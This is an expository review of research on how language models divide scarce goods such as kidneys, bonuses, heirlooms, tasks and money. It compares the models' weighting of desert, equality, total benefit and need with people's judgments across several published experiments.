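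Several models besides Llama put drinking ahead of age, so they gave drinking more weight than people did. But for some of them this depended on the format. When each comparison came in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to always choosing the younger patient. When the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever one the prompt called Patient A.

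Oh and Demberg found similar problems in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025). They repeated a well-known test in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. One attribute in the test, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally or against a red light, is close to desert. Changing the labels on the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's decisions. The models they tested are even older than those in the kidney study, but wording also affects how much newer models give away in dictator games.

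Dickerson and colleagues ran a further experiment on cases that had divided people in earlier research. The descriptions listed each patient's drinking, child dependents, expected gain in years of life and any serious crimes. Models often did not trade off the number of crimes against drinking or dependents, although people were willing to. This is probably the study's best evidence that models use desert, because a criminal record does little to predict how well a kidney will work and the descriptions gave the expected benefit separately. Even so, a model might treat past crimes as a sign that the patient will harm others, which would be a concern about consequences rather than desert.

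### Coin flips and fine-tuning

The researchers then repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it at a fairly steady rate across the pairs, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models seldom chose any of these either.

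They also tried to make models decide more like people by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples came from 132 people who had each decided 40 cases. Four small and mid-sized models trained on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and then predicted the last ten.

| Percentage of human decisions predicted | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Simple decision tree |
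|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients | 54–58 | 69–77 | 78 |
| Two patients or a coin flip | 41–46 | 56–66 | 64 |

Before training, the models did little better than guessing between the two patients, and they chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. After training, they chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did, so the weight these models give to drinking is easy to change. Dickerson and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to nuances that the models failed to learn, which may be part of the explanation. But the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting, so some errors were unavoidable wherever people disagreed. The decision tree, a simple program trained on the same data, did about as well as the best model.

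Fine-tuning led the models to flip coins, but usually not in the cases where the person had. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had.

Putting examples in the prompt worked less well than training. The researchers showed larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy on decisions with two options fell from 60.5 to 57.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58.5 to 64.2 percent. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82 percent, so the examples contained enough information for much better predictions.

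### Why the two kidney studies disagree

Hosseini and colleagues discuss the conflict in an appendix to the later study. They point out that the patients in the earlier study differed in age, dependents and general health, which people commonly accept as reasons to prefer one patient. In the later study, the patients had the same prospects and differed only in a past habit. On this account, models choose readily when they have a legitimate reason, and leave the decision to chance when the patients differ only in how much they are to blame.

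This may well be right, but the appendix does not test it. The experiment there reworded the lottery option but kept the patients the same, so it can't show what would happen if their prospects differed.

The explanation also doesn't fit the three drinking pairs. The patients in each pair already had the same age and number of dependents, but models still chose the lighter drinker. Making patients otherwise identical is therefore not enough to make models leave the choice to chance. Something else must account for the difference, and there are several candidates.

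| | Drinking pairs in the earlier study | Choice vignette in the later study |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Up to two drinks a day before diagnosis | Heavy drinking, drug abuse or smoking |
| Link to kidney failure | Not mentioned | Stated |
| Has the patient stopped? | Not mentioned | Yes, with relapse unlikely |
| Recovery and life expectancy | Not compared | The same for both patients |
| Questions asked alongside | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
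| Other cases in the conversation | Differences in age and dependents | Only cases about harmful habits |
| Models | 2024 to early 2025 | December 2024 to spring 2026 |

The patients' prospects are the most interesting of these, because drinking can count against a patient in two ways. It may be a reason to blame the patient (desert) or a sign that the patient will benefit less from the kidney (efficiency). Suppose a new kidney would last ten years in a light drinker and nine in a heavy drinker. Someone who only wants the kidney to last would choose the light drinker, and so would someone who blames the heavy drinker. If a doctor then says that the kidney would last ten years in either patient, only the person who blames the heavy drinker still has a reason to choose the light drinker.

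The earlier study didn't specify the patients' prospects, so its drinking pairs can't distinguish these two motives in models or in people. The later study ruled out the medical motive. Two thirds of people still favored the patient without the habit, so many of them must have been acting on blame or something like it, but most models no longer favored that patient. The simplest interpretation is that models in the earlier study treated drinking largely as a sign of poor medical prospects, in which case their preference for lighter drinkers is weak evidence that they allocate by desert.

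The hip replacement case, where smoking makes the surgery itself riskier, offers some support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without written reasoning favored the non-smoker in 73 percent of hip replacement trials, compared with 33 percent of kidney trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also favored the non-smoker far more often for hip replacements. But most models did not shift in this way.

Presenting several cases in one conversation probably widened the gap between the two studies' results. In the earlier study, a model had usually just chosen between patients of different ages when it reached a drinking pair, and may have kept choosing a patient instead of flipping a coin. When the researchers put each pair in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two of the drinking pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B always did so in one. In the later study, where every case in the conversation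 concerned a harmful habit, separate conversations made models leave the decision to chance less often. The two studies' results were therefore closer when models couldn't see their previous answers, but a large gap remained.

Differences between the models are hard to rule out, because only Llama-3.3-70B was tested in both studies. In the later study, its choices also depended more on the wording of the lottery option than any other model's did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked that option every time under all four wordings. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give current models the original drinking pairs with a coin flip available and add a sentence about equal prospects to half of the pairs.

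### Output and effort

Work is a better setting than medicine for separating desert from other motives, since nobody's survival depends on the answer. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength is the most force they can produce, and their effort is the share of that strength they use, so

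force = strength × effort

The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight. The researchers wrote 55 scenarios in which the contestants had equal strength, equal effort or equal force. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to rate from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved and, in a second experiment, how large a bonus each should get. People had answered the same questions in earlier studies.

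Suppose Carla has a strength of 8 and uses 50 percent of it, while Dev has a strength of 5 and uses 80 percent. Each produces a force of 4, so together they lift a box that weighs 7. A judge who rewards output gives them equal bonuses, and a judge who rewards effort gives Dev more.

If the box weighs 9, they fail, and a judge can also ask who could have prevented the failure. Dev's force was 4, so Carla needed a force of 5, which required at least 63 percent effort in whole percentages. Of the 50 higher levels of effort she could have chosen, from 51 to 100 percent, 38 would have been enough, which gives a probability of 0.76. Dev had 20 higher levels, and only full effort would have worked, so his probability is 0.05.

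The formula that best matches people's blame combines these probabilities with unused effort. It first averages a contestant's own probability of changing the result with 1 minus the partner's. For Carla this is (0.76 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.86, and for Dev it is (0.05 + 0.24)/2, or about 0.15. It then averages each figure with the contestant's unused effort, 0.50 for Carla and 0.20 for Dev, which gives Carla 0.68 and Dev 0.17. Carla therefore gets about four times as much blame, although both produced the same force.

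Models mostly judged by output. When two contestants produced the same force, all three models gave them similar bonuses, while people gave more to the weaker one who had tried harder. When the contestants made the same effort, people rewarded them equally, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave more to the stronger one. (GPT-4o mini did so only when the pair succeeded.)

The next table shows how closely each model's ratings correlated with people's ratings and with a formula based only on force. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

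| Rating | Compared with | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after failure | People | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| | Force | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Credit after success | People | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| | Force | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Bonus after failure | People | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | Force | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Bonus after success | People | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| | Force | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

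The bonuses people gave correlated at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes with a formula based only on effort. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments depend on force, while people's depend on effort. The figures for blame and bonuses support this, but those for credit are less clear. All three models' credit ratings were closer to people's ratings than to the force formula, so although that formula was the best of the seven the researchers tried, it did not fully describe what the models did.

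These models responded to desert, at least when it took the form of contribution. Researchers who varied effort while holding output fixed would conclude that the models underweight desert, while researchers who varied output would conclude the opposite. The models also rewarded strength, which a contestant may have done nothing to earn. The experiment is a limited test of allocation because the models rated each contestant separately and had no fixed sum to divide, so a bonus for Dev took nothing away from Carla. The prompts also listed each contestant's force as a number, which may have made it easy to judge by output.

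Xiang and colleagues suggest that models might give more weight to effort if the prompt said that the contestants would work together again, but they did not try it. They tested only 2024 versions of the three models, and no repeat with newer models appears to have been published. In the closest recent work, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Okada, Garg and colleagues had pairs of model-based agents with different attitudes to risk make a series of joint decisions. The agents moved toward their partners' choices, as people do, but how they assigned responsibility for a result was unrelated to how much they compromised afterwards. That resembles the judgment–consequence gap, although the agents were not dividing a scarce good.

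### What questionnaires measure

Researchers can also ask a model how much it values desert, and many use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey about moral values. Its original version has a single scale for fairness. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that this scale covers rewarding fairness, punishing cheating and upholding cooperation. A high score could therefore reflect a concern for desert or for reciprocity.

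The second version, the MFQ-2, replaces this scale with one for equality and one for proportionality, the idea that rewards should match merit or contribution. Respondents rate six statements per scale from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score for each scale is the average of its ratings. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. The models are now old, but the scores are useful because they separate equality from proportionality.

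| Model | Equality, Western languages | Proportionality, Western languages | Equality, other languages | Proportionality, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.66 | 4.23 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.59 | 4.00 | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.42 | 3.54 | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The Western languages are English, French, Spanish and Russian, and the others are Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. Every model scored higher on proportionality than on equality in both language groups, by between 0.43 and 1.57 points. On this evidence, the models endorsed desert more than equality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are generally egalitarian.

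Aksoy also compared the models with human respondents in six of the languages. All four models differed significantly from people on equality, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo differed significantly on proportionality. But with so many repeated answers, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The scores may also have been affected by the instructions, which barred models from using words such as "cannot" and "however" or writing anything negative about the subject. These restrictions would discourage a model from qualifying or rejecting a statement.

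Scores on these surveys also shift with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the original questionnaire in six languages and found that the same models appeared to hold different values in different languages. The paper therefore treats the scores as a supplement to tests of what models decide, not as direct evidence of their moral outlook.

The content of the statements also matters. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints part of the MFQ-2. One proportionality statement is about effort (harder-working people should end up with more money) and another is about output (rewards should be in proportion to what people contribute). GPT-4o and the human participants in the box-lifting experiments could therefore get the same proportionality score but pay Carla and Dev differently.

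The equality scale has a similar problem. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), it is meant to capture intuitions about both equal treatment and equal outcomes. But two of its statements are that the world would be better and that society would have fewer problems if everyone had the same income. A model could reject both and still answer that it is unfair to pass over a smoker for a kidney, just as a person can consistently favor unequal pay and equal access to medicine.

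A survey score also can't show underweighting in the sense used here, because it measures how strongly a model agrees with a principle, not how much its allocation changes when a claim gets stronger. Survey answers seem most informative when they concern the decision itself. In the later kidney study, models mostly declined to base the decision on the patient's habit, and when asked afterwards, they agreed that doing so would be unfair. A model's agreement that hard workers should earn more is much less useful for predicting how it would allocate a kidney, or even a bonus between two people who worked equally hard but produced different amounts.

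## Whether models favor equality, total benefit or need

Most models in the later kidney study gave both patients the same chance. This is consistent with favoring either equality or total benefit, because both patients would have benefited equally. To find out what guides a model when desert does not, researchers need cases in which sharing equally, maximizing total benefit and helping the worst-off require different allocations.

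### Criteria that conflict

Economists who study fair division often work with goods that can't be divided, such as heirlooms, and that people value differently. They usually assume that the value of several goods to a person is the sum of their separate values to that person. In the table, vᵢ(Aᵢ) is the value person i places on their own share, and n is the number of people.

| Criterion | Meaning | Condition |
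|---|---|---|
| Equitability | Everyone's share is worth the same to its owner, or as nearly the same as possible | The gap between the highest and lowest vᵢ(Aᵢ) is as small as possible |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody would rather have someone else's share | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every i and j |
| Proportionality | Each person gets at least 1/n of what all the goods are worth to them | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(all goods)/n for every i |
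| Maximin | The worst-off person does as well as possible | The lowest vᵢ(Aᵢ) is as high as possible |
| Efficiency | The total is as large as possible | The sum of all vᵢ(Aᵢ) is as high as possible |

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) includes an example with two people, here called Eva and Felix, and three goods, here a lamp, a radio and a clock. Eva values the lamp at 45, the radio at 20 and the clock at 35. Felix values them at 35, 40 and 25, so the whole set is worth 100 to each.

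| Eva gets | Felix gets | Value to Eva | Value to Felix | Total | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Radio | 45 | 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
| Clock | Lamp | 35 | 35 | 70 | Equitability |
| Lamp | Radio and clock | 45 | 65 | 110 | Maximin |
| Lamp and clock | Radio | 80 | 40 | 120 | Efficiency |

The equitable division wastes the radio, and Eva would rather have Felix's lamp. The maximin division gives the worse-off person 45, the highest amount possible, but Eva values Felix's share at 55. The efficient division gives each good to whoever values it more, but Felix values Eva's share at 60 and his own at 40.

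No division is proportional, because none gives each of them a share they value at 50 or more. For the same reason, handing out all three goods always causes envy, so the envy-free division leaves the clock unallocated.

### Writing a division and choosing one from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten such cases to four models from 2024 and asked for the fairest division, 100 times per case. The cases and the human answers came from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe.

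People were much more likely than the models to equalize what everyone got. In a case with exactly one perfectly equal division, 32.6 percent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

In another case, the equal answer was simple. Three people share three goods and 5 units of money. Giving each person one good can make their shares worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person then brings everyone to 45. Among human respondents, 55.1 percent chose this division, as did GPT-4o in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never chose it.

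Across all ten cases, the most common kind of human answer was perfectly equal and met none of the other criteria, though it made up only 12.4 percent of human answers. Llama's most common answer had the largest total benefit. GPT-4o and Claude most often gave divisions that were Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, but met none of the fairness criteria. Gemini's most common answer was envy-free.

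The results changed for two of the models when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions that people had often proposed. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five cases, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama chose it less than 2 percent of the time, and Gemini most often picked the division with the largest total.

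So GPT-4o and Claude seem to have had trouble finding equal divisions, which is different from disliking them. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, reads the results the same way, noting that models struggled even when explicitly asked for equality. GPT-4o succeeded about 17 percent of the time when told to care about minimizing inequality, and the other models hardly ever did. In their explanations, the models also described handing out goods one by one to people who valued them highly, which often produces a large total or an envy-free division but rarely an equal one. A model from 2026 should be able to do sums this small, so the free-form results may well be out of date. The menu results are better evidence of what a model favors, although they were not very stable. Telling the models how many people had chosen each option significantly changed their most frequent choice.

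### Models told only to be fair

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three models from 2024 to divide goods "fairly" in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, without defining the term. They had no human participants, and compared the models' divisions with those of a standard algorithm that multiplies the values of everyone's shares and picks the division with the largest product.

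Since an envy-free division often doesn't exist, they measured a weaker criterion, envy-freeness up to one good. It allows one person to envy another as long as the envy would disappear if the other person gave up a single item. A division's score is the largest α, up to 1, for which

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α × vᵢ(Aⱼ without one good)

holds for every pair of people. A score of 0.35 means that somebody values their own share at only 35 percent of another person's, even after the best item has gone from it.

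| | Average envy score | Percentage of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 94 |
| Algorithm | 1.00 | 86 |

The models came closer to the largest possible total benefit than the algorithm did, but left far more envy. The difference grew when some people valued everything more highly than others did. In those cases, the models raised the total by giving those people most of the goods. The results were similar whether the goods were heirlooms for siblings or machines for corporate teams.

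Ease can't fully explain why the models favored the total. The prompt told them to return only the division, with no reasoning, and giving each item to the person with the highest number is about the easiest rule to follow under that restriction. But when Cookson and colleagues stated the envy criterion as a pure math problem, without mentioning fairness or allocation, GPT-4o and Gemini kept to it much better, even when this greatly reduced the total. When the prompt gave the same criterion as a definition of fairness, the two models' scores on it still fell as it conflicted more sharply with the total. They could therefore produce divisions with less envy than the ones they gave when asked to be fair. Claude favored the total under both wordings.

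It is also unclear how the models interpreted the numbers. A person might value everything highly because they are desperate or because they are easily pleased, and the prompts didn't include the reason. Giving this person more maximizes the total benefit, but a model might also do so because it interprets the high values as a sign of need.

### Handing out work

The Social Welfare Function benchmark tests a longer series of decisions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign question-answering and math tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models over roughly 100 rounds. Each task counts as a benefit to whoever receives it, as a paid job would. The benchmark uses three measures:

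- return = correct answers ÷ cost of producing all the answers
- equality = 1 − Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got
- score = equality × return

The recipients differ in ability, so an allocator can get a higher return by giving most of the work to a few of them.

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
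| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: among the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, putting total output ahead of equality. All 20 distributed work less equally than random assignment. But they were not very good at maximizing output, and none reached even 60 percent of the return of the simple rule in the last row. Random assignment would have placed sixth on the leaderboard, and the rule that favors whoever has had the fewest tasks beat every model.

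This is partly because some models relied on reputation. Each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability, and several otherwise strong models, including GPT-5, kept following these ratings instead of later results. Much of the inequality they produced therefore did little to increase output.

The benchmark also can't distinguish efficiency from desert. A recipient that has solved its earlier tasks cheaply is the best choice for raising the return, and has arguably earned the next job as well. A manager who cared only about merit would therefore concentrate the work in much the same way as one who cared only about the return. Shi and colleagues didn't run the task with people, so nobody knows whether human managers would have divided the work more equally.

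The models' priorities were easy to shift. For ten of the models, Shi and colleagues added one of four kinds of persuasion to the instructions.

| Persuasion | Average change in equality | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Penalty for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Evidence and appeals to social standards | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

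The threat of a penalty raised Claude Sonnet 4's equality score the most, by 0.23. Shorter answers lowered equality scores. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in a single sentence.

### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), the model is itself a claimant, one of four pirates who have divided ten items. It is told which items it received and what each of the ten is worth to it. In one example, the treasure is worth $236 to the model and its share is worth $73. Proportionality requires only $59, so this share is proportional. Depending on the version, the model reports whether its share is acceptable or whether it would like to swap with another pirate.

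Han and colleagues compared models with people unusually closely, matching each of 150 simulated participants per model to one of 150 human participants who had answered the same ten questions in the same order. The models gave the same answer as their human counterparts 55 percent (DeepSeek-R1) to 67 percent (Phi-4, a small model) of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, agreed 61 percent of the time. No model could have reached 100 percent, because people often disagreed about the same share. Models agreed with people most when the share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

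Most models set a stricter standard than people. One comparison covered shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker criteria. When respondents saw only their own share, people accepted 80 percent of these and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 percent. When they saw everyone's share, people accepted 86 percent and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent, probably because the model could now see shares it would have preferred. The large exception was a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, which accepted 77 and 73 percent in the two conditions. Most models did, however, accept envy-free divisions more often than people did.

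This strictness is weak evidence of a commitment to equality, because a claimant who rejects a small share may just want more. The swaps suggest that self-interest played a part. Models made mutually beneficial swaps more than 80 percent of the time, while people made them less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. The written reasoning of three models also suggests self-interest, since they mostly considered only their own payoff when deciding whether to swap, unless the division was already envy-free. They mostly checked for proportionality or envy when judging whether their share was acceptable.

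Han and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions, but only by giving the most common human answer more often, and it got no better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by more than 40 percent. Han and colleagues think there are too few human answers to teach a model the full range of people's views, which fits the limited success of fine-tuning in the earlier kidney study.

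### Why models can look both egalitarian and utilitarian

The later kidney study suggests that language models are egalitarian, while the Social Welfare Function benchmark suggests that they are utilitarian. Both descriptions can be accurate because the two studies gave the models different tasks.

| Study | Role | Good | Answer | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Third party | One kidney | Choose a patient or chance | Equal chances |
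| Hosseini and Khanna | Third party | Several items | Write a division | Efficient or envy-free |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Third party | Several items | Choose from a menu | Equal value for two models, not for the other two |
| Cookson and colleagues | Third party | Several items | Write a division without reasoning | Large total, much envy |
| Shi and colleagues | Manager | A stream of tasks | Choose one recipient per round | Unequal, with moderate returns |
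| Han and colleagues | Claimant | Ten items | Accept or swap | Strict about envy |

The models also differ in age, but that can't explain all the differences in their results, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored efficient divisions when writing their own and equal divisions when choosing from a menu.

"Equal" also has more than one meaning in these studies. In the kidney case it means that everyone has the same chance, while equitability means that each person's share is worth the same to them. Hosseini and Khanna found a case in which equal treatment did not produce equal results. When everyone valued the goods identically and there was also money to divide, all the models except GPT-4o split the money equally. This left some people better off than others, although an unequal split would have made them equally well off.

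A model that divides money equally and gives each object to whoever values it most would look egalitarian with a cash windfall and utilitarian with a set of heirlooms. No one has shown that models follow such a rule, but it would account for a good part of the table. (Researchers also estimate models' dislike of inequality from dictator games, where the model's own payoff is at stake.)

### Need against other claims

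These experiments provide little evidence about need. Most of them give a number for how much each person values a good, but no information about how badly off that person is. *Fair Like Us?* leaves out need and merit by design, because its criteria treat the claimants as anonymous.

In one experiment, AI agents have to weigh the interests of the worst-off against total income. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known study by Frohlich and Oppenheimer with groups of AI agents. Each group has to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members know which income class they will belong to.

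Suppose one policy pays the three classes $8,000, $40,000 and $72,000, a second pays $15,000, $35,000 and $55,000, and a third pays $18,000, $24,000 and $30,000. The first has the highest average, and the third is best for the lowest class. A group that maximizes the average while guaranteeing everyone at least $12,000 would choose the second. Both the human groups and the AI groups most often favored this kind of compromise, and the AI groups did so more consistently. The results depended on which model the agents used and on the language of their character descriptions. However, the agents could end up in the lowest class themselves, so their support for a minimum income may reflect insurance against that outcome as much as concern for people in need.

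*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested whether models favor people from poorer countries. A model plays a professor who can send a paper, a dataset or a CV to only one of two researchers with the same academic rank. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the researcher from the Global South (broadly, the developing countries) 75 to 87 percent of the time, averaged over both orders of presentation. They almost always chose researchers from countries such as Rwanda and Uganda, but chose those from Qatar or Saudi Arabia much less often. When both countries had the same income, the preference was weak or absent, which suggests that the models were responding to poverty rather than the regional label. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favored the Global North regardless of income.

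AlDahoul and colleagues had no matched human participants. An earlier audit of real email requests, which inspired their study, found that people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive a paywalled article than people with German names. The large models did roughly the opposite, though the academics in the audit did not have to choose between two requests. The study did not set need against desert, because neither researcher had done more to earn the paper. National income is also a crude measure of individual need. Claude occasionally refused to choose, usually on the ground that deciding by nationality would be discrimination.

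The most relevant experiment, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), varies why someone is in need. It gave 14 models written appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. One rent appeal has versions in which the claimant was laid off after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding something better, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. In another version, the drinker has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days. The models rated and ranked the appeals and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

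| Comparison | Average difference in the money received |
|---|---|
| Outside cause over the claimant's own choice | $469 |
| Claimant's own choice over a stigmatized cause, such as drinking | $691 |
| Stigmatized cause with an effort to recover over one without | $795 |

An equal split among five claimants would give each $2,000, so these differences are large. The typical model split the money equally every time when appeals differed only in the claimants' names, but in only 3 percent of cases when they differed only in the cause of the need.

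These models clearly responded to desert, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to let responsibility affect what people receive. The effect was strongest in large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 without written reasoning always left the kidney to chance, yet the cause of need had a fairly large effect on its answers in Lukk's benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that money can be divided. A model can give a drinker $1,500 instead of $2,000 and still help, but a patient passed over for a kidney gets nothing.

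Some of the difference may come from efficiency, since a claimant who is still drinking might soon need help again. Efficiency is a weaker explanation for the gap between claimants who were laid off and those who quit, because both are out of work and face the same eviction.

Lukk says that the models robustly reproduce human judgments of deservingness. The direction matches what surveys find, but Lukk had no human participants divide the same $10,000, so we can't tell whether the models give desert as much weight as people do. A model that took $469 from the claimant who quit would be underweighting desert if people would have taken $1,000, and overweighting it if they would have taken $200.

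Even this experiment doesn't test need against desert, because appeals that differ only in their cause describe the same hardship. A direct test would vary need and desert independently, for example by having Ana pack more boxes while Ben is poorer, and would give the same cases to people. No such test with language models seems to have been published. The closest one with human answers is probably the earlier kidney study, in which some pairs compared a patient who drank less with one who had more children to support. But both patients needed the kidney equally, so the greater need was the children's.

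## Whether models are more generous than people when nothing is owed

A dictator game played with a windfall involves no claims of desert, reciprocity or need. People still give away about 28 percent of it on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure and reports that most of the eight language models it tested on the task usually gave half.

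*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also shared more than people did. Those models are now mainly of historical interest.

Many models share a windfall more generously than people do. This doesn't show how they weigh desert, since a person might happily share a lottery prize but keep their wages.

### Earning the money first

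A better test is a dictator game with earned money. Players do a task, such as a quiz, and their pay depends on how well they do. One player then decides how much of their earnings to give away. A second group receives the same sums as a gift, and the difference in giving between the groups measures how strongly people respond to desert.

Suppose people give $2.80 out of a $10 windfall and $1.00 out of $10 in wages, a drop of $1.80. A model that gives $5.00 and $3.20 is more generous in both cases but responds to desert just as strongly, because its giving also drops by $1.80. A model that gives $5.00 both times underweights desert.

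People tend to keep more of what they have worked for. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, explain that a sender who has put in effort may feel that the recipient deserves less. Most impartial spectators also accept more inequality between other people when it comes from performance than when it comes from luck.

The spectator results are easier to interpret, because a dictator who keeps their wages may be using their own effort as an excuse to keep the money. One way to check is to let the recipient earn the money instead. A dictator who cares about desert should then give more than they would from a windfall, while one who was looking for an excuse has no reason to.

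Nobody appears to have published an earned-money dictator game with language models. Designing one would take some care, because a model can complete a quiz, but it is unclear whether the effort is a burden to it. Telling a model that it has worked for the money would make the game closer to a vignette.

### Putting a number on the dislike of unequal splits

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly models avoid unequal splits. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in a variant of the dictator game. The second player could refuse the offer, but the first player would then keep the whole pot, so a low offer carried no risk.

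They used a version of a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. If p is the share of the pot that the first player offers, the value of that offer to the first player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than the other player, and the third is a penalty for ending up with less. (Economists usually attach the two Greek letters the other way round.)

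A player who offers $20 from a $100 pot keeps 0.8 of the pot and ends up 0.6 of the pot ahead of the recipient. If α is 0.4, the offer is worth 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56. Offering nothing is worth 0.60 and an equal split 0.50, so the player does best by keeping everything. If α is 1.5, offering $20 is worth −0.10, offering nothing −0.50 and an equal split 0.50, so the equal split is best.

The best choice changes when α is 0.5 because, below an equal split, each extra dollar offered costs the player a dollar but narrows the gap by two. Above an equal split, each extra dollar costs the player a dollar and puts them further behind, so no positive values of α and β can explain an offer of more than half.

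Real choices vary, so Cook and colleagues assumed that the probability of each offer is proportional to e^(v(p)/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. The table shows their estimates as ordinary numbers, converted from the logarithms they report. The last three columns give the average offer, as a percentage of the pot, under three descriptions of the game.

| | α (being ahead) | β (being behind) | Model divides with the user | Model plays "Player A" | Model advises Player A |
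|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
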